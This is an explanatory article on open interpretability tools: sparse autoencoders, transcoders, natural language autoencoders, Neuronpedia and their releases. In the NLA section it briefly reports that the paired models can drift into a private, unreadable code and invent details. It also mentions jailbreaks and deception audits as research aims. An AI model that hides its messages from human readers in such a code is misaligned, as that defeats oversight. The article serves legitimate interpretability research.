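# Open interpretability artifacts and the growth of independent alignment research

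## What is an open interpretability artifact?

An open interpretability artifact is anything its makers release to the public that helps people study an AI model's internals, such as a trained dictionary of internal features, a website for browsing that dictionary, a code library or a tutorial. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a model computes between reading a text and producing an answer, and what those computations represent. Much of the interest in it comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because a model's output often reveals little about how the model produced it. Some interpretability tools are expensive to build, but since 2023 AI companies, non-profit groups and individuals have given many tools away.

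A tool of this sort is most useful when other people can also run the model it describes, so many artifacts accompany open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, notes that outsiders struggle to build on dictionaries for proprietary models.

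The hope behind the releases is that free tools will bring more people into the field, who will produce more findings, which will make AI systems safer. Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeds. For example, many newcomers may join but find little, or they may produce many findings that do nothing for alignment.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes the residual stream, the most important of these lists, as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last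 layer, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token. Inside each layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately. The units of the MLP are the model's neurons.

The natural way to read an activation, asking what makes each neuron fire, works for some neurons and fails badly for others. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and seeing one fire reveals very little about what the model is processing.

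The standard explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this account, the meaningful unit is a feature, which is a direction in activation space that seems to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the list. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can store more features than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, because each active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

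Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when features were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. They added that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

If a model holds more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, which makes them polysemantic. But polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model must guess among three tokens for the others, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two inputs, the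 model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favors the polysemantic neuron, though nothing is in superposition. Superposition is thus a working hypothesis, and doubts about it also apply to the tools that rely on it.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few features drawn from a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. The learned set of features is a dictionary, and the usual device for learning it is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from only a few features at a time. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in this way, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The version in Lieberum and colleagues has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

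$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

Here **x** is the activation, a list of *n* numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> and adds a list of constants **b**<sub>enc</sub> to get one value for each of the dictionary's *M* features, where *M* is much larger than *n*. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above that feature's positive threshold, an entry in the list **θ**, and otherwise sets it to zero. The result, **f**(**x**), is the list of feature strengths.

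The decoder converts the feature strengths back into **x̂**, a reconstruction of **x**. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, fixed at length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results, and adds another list of constants, **b**<sub>dec</sub>. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between **x** and **x̂**. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which ‖**f**(**x**)‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of features with non-zero strength and λ is a positive number that sets how much each one adds to the loss.

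A two-number activation is enough to see the loss at work. Let **x** be (3, 4), set the constants to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. There are two obvious ways to write the activation:

$$(3,4) = 3\cdot(1,0) + 4\cdot(0,1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (3,4) = 5\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)$$

Both versions have zero reconstruction error. The penalty is 2λ for the version with two features and λ for the version with one, so the diagonal direction alone has a lower total loss for any positive λ.

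For the activation (3.1, 4), the best fit using only the diagonal direction (0.6, 0.8) has a squared error of 0.0064, but it still gives the lower loss if λ is larger than 0.0064. Training averages the loss over billions of activations, so the direction is worth including in the dictionary only if many of them lie close to it.

The encoder also has to find the answer that uses the fewest features, and it does this with a threshold. Suppose it measures how far the activation points along each of three directions and gets 3, 4 and 5. Older SAEs used a plain ReLU, which removes only negative values, so all three would pass and the decoder would return (6, 8), double the right answer. Subtracting 4 from every value would remove the two unwanted features, but it would also cut the 5 to 1. A threshold of 4.5 removes the 3 and the 4 and leaves the 5 unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum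 and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which use thresholds like this to remove unwanted features without understating the strength of the others. On Gemma 2 9B, their reconstructions matched or beat those of the leading alternatives at the same sparsity.

Their penalty also differs from the older L1 penalty used by Bricken and colleagues, which adds up the features' strengths instead of counting the features. In the example, the L1 penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so the ranking is the same. But L1 also makes the SAE underestimate the strength *s* of the diagonal feature, because the total (5 − *s*)² + λ*s* is smallest at *s* = 5 − λ/2, slightly below the true value of 5. Counting avoids this, but a slight move of a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives ordinary training no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by estimating the slope of the average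 loss from the values close to the threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the count but penalised its squared distance from a target number of active features.

### Naming, tracing, reading and altering

The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so training yields numbered directions that somebody has to interpret. The common shortcut is to collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, show them to a language model and ask for a short description, known as an automatic explanation. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, displays two such labels for feature 9083 in a dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained for GPT-2 Small, an early open-weight model. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "reference citations commonly found in academic writing", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to academic citations". Their agreement is reassuring, but both labels could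 miss other things that activate the feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any label as a hypothesis to test on unseen text that includes near misses.

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, but not how the next MLP turns some features into others. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that, with transcoders, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one is the product of the earlier feature's current strength and a connection weight that is the same for every input. Following the largest products backwards from an output gives an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing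 that output. The features were about as readable as an SAE's. In a blind comparison, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

A lens is a fixed map that turns an activation into words the model is disposed to say. The simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which converts activations into word scores. It works poorly in early layers, where the model uses a different internal format. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would alter the final layer at the same token and at later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by its layer's matrix, applies the usual conversion and looks at the top-scoring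 words. The method is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. With a dictionary, the user picks new strengths **f**′ and replaces **x** with **x** + *W*<sub>dec</sub>(**f**′ − **f**). In the toy example, raising the diagonal feature from 5 to 10 moves the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same formula to transcoder features. Steering does not require an SAE, because it also works with directions from other sources. A successful edit does not necessarily show how the model normally reaches its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which the edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before.

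### Four kinds of artifact

The first kind of artifact is fitted to a particular model: dictionaries, transcoders, lenses, and natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of language models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Users don't have to train these artifacts themselves. Training an SAE requires running the model over billions of tokens, storing or regenerating the activations, and tuning the balance between error and sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues said they released theirs because this work is expensive. Fitted artifacts are also narrow in scope. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page identifies each dictionary by its model, layer and author, and a dictionary for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small provides no direct information about another model.

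Feature browsers are websites that show what activates each feature and let visitors search, test and alter features. They run the model, gather examples and draw charts so that visitors don't have to. Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages for the features of 90 dictionaries along with their paper. Neuronpedia offers the same kind of service for many models and research groups, with "no setup and no GPU" (the processor that large models normally need), according to its *Introduction*.

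Code libraries help people run their own experiments by providing the software to read and change a model's activations. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load a released dictionary with the SAELens library in two Python statements.

Teaching material helps people learn the methods faster than they could from research papers and other people's code. Google PAIR, for example, made an interactive explainer with a searchable map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features. The four kinds of artifact are often released together. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to downloadable weights, a demonstration on Neuronpedia and a tutorial notebook, so it is hard to tell afterwards which part a given user needed.

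### Who counts as independent?

An independent researcher, in the broadest useful sense, is someone who works outside the laboratory that made the model or artifact. The term covers people in very different positions, including hobbyists with no institution behind them. Regardless of its author's affiliation, the code repository *JLence* shows what is feasible with a hobbyist's equipment. It reproduces the Jacobian lens on a single Mac for models of up to nine billion parameters, using a few hundred lines of code written from the published description.

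Students and academics have supervisors and sometimes a computing cluster. Training programmes such as MATS, which runs research placements in AI safety, give participants a mentor and a cohort. Some participants later build the infrastructure themselves. One scholar from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which makes interpretability tools. Staff at non-profits and smaller companies do the work for a salary. By the broad definition, even an Anthropic employee who studies Gemma with Google's dictionaries is independent.

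The researchers closest to the laboratories are the fellows they pay. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing describes four months of full-time research with a stipend of $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and direct mentorship from Anthropic researchers. The stipend and computing total roughly $125,000 per fellow. Yet these fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, much as an outsider would.

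Any count of outside contributions depends on how one defines "outside". The transcoder paper's first two authors were at Yale and Columbia, while the third, Neel Nanda, is listed as a Google DeepMind researcher in the Gemma Scope paper of the same year. The transcoder paper therefore counts as outside work if one goes by first author, but not if one excludes every paper with a laboratory co-author. Such collaboration is common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and half a dozen universities.

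Where to draw the line depends on the question being asked. A fellow's paper is fair evidence that good work can be done without access to a laboratory's private models. It is much weaker evidence that a free dictionary is enough to get an outsider started, because the fellow also had a salary, a computing budget and an expert to ask.

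## Which dictionaries and reading tools have been released, and for which models?

The first public dictionaries were for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom published SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. Connor Kissane and colleagues trained others for the attention layers. OpenAI added its own dictionaries in June 2024. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using them requires centring and rescaling each activation before encoding it, whereas Google's later dictionaries accept unmodified activations.

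OpenAI and Anthropic kept their much larger dictionaries private. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's largest for GPT-4 had 16 million features and Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. So in mid-2024, outsiders could study the internals of weaker models directly but had to rely on published accounts for stronger ones.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope brought public dictionaries to modern models in July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. They used two dictionary sizes at each place. The two models have 26 and 42 layers, which gives (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs, nearly all of the "more than 400" in the main release. The rest cover only selected layers.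 They include dictionaries of about a million features, and SAEs for three layers each of the 27-billion-parameter model and the chat-tuned 9B model. Google also released transcoders for the 2B model.

The count passes 2,000 because each SAE comes in several versions, with different limits on how many features are active at once. Nobody knows the right number, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality. *Massive Activations* illustrates the trade-off between using fewer features and explaining more of the activations, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 6 of the 2B model. The version that uses an average of 38 features per token leaves 22.6% of the variation in the activations unexplained, while the version that uses 76 leaves 18.6%.

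Most earlier dictionaries for modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues built many dictionaries because they thought researchers would need them for every layer and sublayer to trace how a model computes one concept from others.

The dictionaries' CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they credit Google. Gemma 2 has its own custom licence, so anyone who uses both must follow both sets of terms.

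### Gemma Scope 2 and Matryoshka training

In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues extended the work to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, under the same licence. This time even the largest model has SAEs and transcoders at every layer. They wrote in the announcement that the release contains over a trillion trained parameters in total and is, to their knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory.

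Every dictionary also has a counterpart for the chat-tuned version of its model. The researchers made these by training the finished dictionaries further on Gemma's own answers to prompts from public collections. The first Gemma Scope offered very little for chat models, even though they show many of the behaviours that interest safety researchers, such as refusing harmful requests.

Some of the new artifacts span several layers, because a dictionary for a single layer gives an incomplete picture of a concept that a model spreads over several. Google trained crosscoders on four layers of each model. Each crosscoder feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones. Cross-layer transcoders do the same for the MLPs' computation. Their size grows with the square of the number of layers, so Google trained them only for the two smallest models. The ordinary transcoders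 come with and without a direct linear path from input to output, which leaves the features to represent only what a linear map cannot.

The new SAEs also use Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, which addresses a fault caused by the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so that its activation for a dog is (1, 1). A faithful dictionary would have a feature for each direction and use both, at a penalty of 2λ. But a dictionary with one combined direction for dogs, halfway between the two, can rebuild (1, 1) with a single feature, at a penalty of λ. Training therefore favors the combined direction, and the "animal" feature doesn't activate on dogs. Someone who looked at the texts that activate it would still label it "animal" and probably wouldn't notice that dogs were missing.

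Matryoshka training puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to give a usable reconstruction without the others. In its simplest form, with nested groups made up of the first *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to all *M* features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_k}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

where **x̂**<sub>1:*m*</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only. Let the first group hold just the "animal" feature and the second hold the full dictionary, which rebuilds the dog activation exactly in either version. If the "animal" feature fires on the dog, the first group returns (1, 0), its squared error is 1, and the total loss is 1 + 2λ. If the feature stays silent, the first group's error is 2 and the total is 2 + λ. The faithful dictionary now wins whenever λ is below 1. Early features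 thus tend to stand for broad concepts and later ones for details. McDougall and colleagues credit the technique with finding more useful concepts and correcting certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

### Dictionaries for Llama and Qwen

Researchers outside Meta made the dictionaries for its Llama models. Zhengfu He and colleagues at Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai released Llama Scope in October 2024 through the OpenMOSS project. It contains 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers, and each has four dictionaries in each of two sizes. A quarter of the dictionaries are transcoders. The team trained them all on SlimPajama, whereas Google used private data for its dictionaries. Because SlimPajama is public, anyone with the hardware can repeat the training or check which texts a feature might have come from.

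During training, He and colleagues limited the number of active features by keeping only the *K* strongest for each token. This makes sparsity easy to set, but it can turn off a feature merely because others are stronger. After training, they replaced the fixed count with a threshold that lets *K* features through on average, so whether a feature is active depends only on its own strength.

In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire released one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than twice the size of any that Google's suites cover. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that real conversations with chatbots were effective training data. Each SAE covers a single layer, the 19th in the smaller model and the 50th in the larger. Researchers can use it to look for a concept or steer the model with one, but not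 to follow a computation from layer to layer.

Alibaba released Qwen-Scope for seven of its own open-weight models in the spring of 2026. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, count 14 groups of SAEs, each with one SAE for every layer of a model, for a total of 544 SAEs. Two of the seven models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream and has no transcoders. Alibaba Cloud says the training sample was half a billion tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each SAE in Gemma Scope. Less training text does not necessarily produce a worse dictionary, and Deng and colleagues report that almost none of the features in their SAEs are dead (never activate).

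For six of the seven models, the SAEs are for the base version, before the training that turns it into a chatbot. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of the gap with SAEs for chat-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These SAEs were trained on public text and also cover the attention and MLP outputs.

Qwen-Scope's terms are much stricter than Google's. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released it under a custom licence. The model card forbids using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also bans harmful content that violates public order, good morals and "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorization automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean. The scope of the first prohibition is unclear. Alibaba presents the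 features as a way to control and retrain Qwen models, but a business that steers Qwen inside a product might not count as doing scientific research.

### Dictionaries from individuals and small companies

Smaller efforts cover some of the models that big suites leave out. Qwen-Scope has nothing for Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, but at least two personal accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offer SAEs for it. *REINS SAE* accompanies a research paper and covers the model layer by layer, with 0.6% of features dead. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, by caiovicentino1, covers one layer, with only 61% of features reported as alive. The two makers may have measured this differently, but the figures suggest how much quality can vary between dictionaries that look alike to someone browsing. According to the REINS page, good diagnostics do not establish what any single feature means.

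Small dictionaries can take little compute to train. According to its entry, Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours on one consumer graphics card, including the time to collect the activations. It is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Not all of these projects are about safety. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* provides SAEs trained only on code for all 64 layers of Qwen 3.8 27B. Its maker built it to choose features for training a draft model, a small model that speeds up a large one by guessing its next tokens.

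### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences, whereas a dictionary leaves someone to work out what each feature means. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic published it in May 2026. A researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) begin with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. A language model normally first converts each token into a list of numbers, but for the placeholder the researchers insert the scaled activation instead. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets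 of text.

The other copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. Training minimises the average squared error of that guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\mathbf{h})$$

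Here **h** is the activation, scaled to length 1, AV is the verbalizer, *z* is the text it writes, and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

where **h̄** is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no more help than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

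The loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became increasingly garbled while the scores rose. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what information a language model would be using there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's description from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. This warm start alone typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

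The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that gave the closest reconstructions more likely. A penalty for straying from the original way of writing helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the new descriptions. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

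A description with a high score can still contain false statements, because the loss applies to the text as a whole. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details usually fit the general theme, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. Invented details about the text are easy to check, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE has less room to do so because it applies a simple calculation to the activation.

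Anthropic released the training code and four trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs), all for other companies' open-weight models. kitft's *NLA Models* collection on Hugging Face has NLAs for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 32 of Gemma 3 12B, layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. According to SourcePulse's *natural_language_autoencoders by kitft*, the code has an Apache 2.0 licence and the trained NLAs inherit the terms of the models they came from. People can try the NLAs on Neuronpedia, which invites them to train and submit their own.

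Others have adapted the method to newer models. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a score that rose from 53% to about 78% during reinforcement learning. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* provides an NLA for Gemma 4 26B. It is labelled a work in progress, and its final test used only 20 prompts.

### Whose models, and for what purpose?

| Maker | Date | Models | Contents | Terms |
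|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Early 2024 | GPT-2 Small | SAEs for the residual stream, every layer | Public download |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 Small | SAEs | Public download |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 with sparsity variants; some transcoders | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Fudan University and partners (Llama Scope) | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs and transcoders, every layer | Public download |
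| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One SAE per model | Public download |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders, every layer; some multi-layer dictionaries | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) | Spring 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | SAEs for the residual stream, every layer | Custom licence with limits on use |
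| Anthropic (NLAs) | May 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | One NLA per model; training code | Apache 2.0 for code; base model's terms for NLAs |
| Kroonen AI | 2026 | Qwen 3.5 9B | One SAE | Apache 2.0 |

Google and Alibaba both released dictionaries for their own open-weight models, but they gave different reasons. Google's were mostly about safety. When they announced the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues hoped outside research would lead to better safeguards against hallucinations and against deception by autonomous AI agents. They also hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", which would benefit Google as well as the field. McDougall and colleagues wrote that the quality of the research that followed had encouraged them to release more. They wanted people to use the second suite to audit AI agents and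 study problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy.

Alibaba put product development first. Deng and colleagues want interpretability to become a practical way of controlling and improving models, and much of their paper demonstrates such uses. In one demonstration, a small Qwen model sometimes slipped into Chinese while answering in another language. They found features that represent particular languages and fine-tuned the model with a penalty on the Chinese features, which reduced the rate of such slips from 0.81% to 0.22%. They list audits for deception and hidden objectives as possible uses for future work.

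The groups that trained dictionaries for Llama had no models of their own to promote. Zhengfu He and colleagues wanted to save other researchers from training the same dictionaries again, and to give them a "common language" for comparing findings. Goodfire said it wanted to speed up interpretability research. It also had a commercial interest, since its Ember service uses the same SAEs, and in its announcement it invited companies that want to understand their own models to get in touch.

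Anthropic said it released the NLA code and models to support further development and give other researchers hands-on experience. It has also trained NLAs for several Claude models but has not released them. Anthropic has published the methods for the Jacobian lens and attribution graphs too, but people outside the company can apply them only to models whose weights they can download. They can draw attribution graphs for those models with a library called circuit-tracer.

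Outsiders could do little with a dictionary for Claude because they cannot see its activations. An NLA for Claude would reveal much more than a dictionary. The verbalizer for Qwen 2.5 7B is a fine-tuned copy of the entire model, as kitft notes in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. Such a copy is useless as a general-purpose language model, but a verbalizer for Claude would still expose Claude's architecture and parameters close to Claude's.

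## What can a feature browser do for someone with no computing hardware?

Someone without a graphics card can study many models through a feature browser. The main one is Neuronpedia, whose home page lists about 40 open-weight models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Visitors can look up features, trace how a model reached an answer, and try to change that answer.

### Inside a feature page

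Neuronpedia prepares most of a feature's page in advance. One Gemma Scope dictionary has 16,384 features for the residual stream at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B. To build their pages, Neuronpedia ran the model on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of text, and recorded where each feature fired. Feature 2420 is active on 0.149% of tokens, or about 7,000 in a sample of that size. That is too many to read, so a feature's page shows the passages with the strongest activations.

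The page also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Feature 2420 promotes "Austin" the most, followed by "Buda", a town just outside Austin. The names of three counties in and around the city appear further down the list. "Dallas" is among the tokens it suppresses most. The list also includes noise, such as "Zentral" and "Fixed".

Language models then write the labels. For feature 2420, GPT-4o mini wrote "locations and geographic references within a specific region", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Texas locations or legal citations", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "Texas legal text". None of these labels mentions Austin. They may accurately describe the texts that activate the feature, but the token list is a better guide to its effect on the output.

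Neuronpedia's older labelling method gives a language model only the passages that activate a feature. Johnny Lin, who created the site, introduced a new method in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that also supplies the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come right after each peak in activation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the old method, labelled a feature that activates just before the number 8 "citation numbers", while the new method produced "say 8". Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts. The labelling model receives only 24 tokens around each peak, according to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page.

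According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, some labels have a score of up to 100, which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 helps to calculate. In OpenAI's 2023 method for neurons, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token of some passages. The closer the predictions are to the real values, the higher the score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five ways to score labels that need less compute. One of them measures how the output changes when somebody alters the feature, and it can explain features that the other methods miss.

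A visitor can also test a label by typing in new text and seeing where the feature fires. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) calls this step crucial. For feature 2420, a visitor might try a sentence about Austin, one about Houston and one from a Texas statute. If only the sentence from the statute activates the feature, "Texas legal text" is the best of the three labels.

### Searching, steering and downloading

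A user who doesn't know a feature's number can search by label or paste in some text. Label search compares the meaning of a query with the labels of over 50 million features. Its results are only as good as the labels, so a search for "Austin" might rank feature 2420 low. If the user pastes in text, the server runs the model on it and lists the features that fire most strongly, whatever their labels.

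A visitor steers a model by choosing one or more features, setting their strength and entering a prompt. They can also fix the random seed, so that a change in the answer is less likely to be due to chance. Neuronpedia saves search and steering results, so anyone who opens a shared link sees them without the server running the model again.

Programs can use the same functions through an interface (API) that opened in March 2024. A user can get a feature's data by adding a few characters to its web address. In a message quoted in the comments under *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin asked people not to do this "100,000 times in a loop" and offered a bulk file instead. By June 2025, the site's record was 100,000 API calls in a day. It now offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data for download. Someone can therefore compare the labels of every feature in a dictionary on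 an ordinary computer, without the model.

### From Dallas to Austin in a browser

A newcomer can also investigate a whole answer. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma 2 2B continues with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model may have reached this answer by identifying the state first and then its capital, or just by having learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

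The investigation starts on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page. The user selects Gemma 2 2B, clicks "New Graph" and types the sentence. A few seconds later, an attribution graph appears, with the prompt along the bottom and the most likely next tokens at the top. Most of the dots in between, called nodes, are transcoder features that were active on this prompt. Clicking a node shows its details and lists the nodes that contributed most to it and those it affected most. A good way to read the graph is to start at "Austin" and work backwards.

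The user then pins the nodes that look important and groups those that seem to do the same job. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the software that draws these graphs, comes with an annotated example. Its "Texas" group has six features at the word "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20. Its group for capital cities includes a feature described as a mix of locations, political words and code under the older labelling method, and as "cities" under the newer one. Grouping is a matter of judgement, so two people could group the same graph differently.

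The groups suggest that "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The user can test this hypothesis with the "Steer" button. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Lin shows that turning down the "capital" group makes the model answer with the state, "Texas", instead of its capital. Turning down the "Texas" group makes the model answer "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York.

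The user can also add a feature that isn't in the graph. Lin recommends searching the later layers for one. After finding a California feature, the user chooses the word where it should apply, sets its strength and clicks "Steer". The answer changes to "Sacramento".

Lin considers results like these "pretty strong evidence" but not proof. In a joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that Gemma also uses shortcut paths from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", so both explanations are partly right. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. A sensible control is to steer a different, irrelevant feature by the same amount and check that the answer is still "Austin".

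Hanna and colleagues ran a version of the California experiment. They made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland, which gave them a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. For a slightly different wording of the prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

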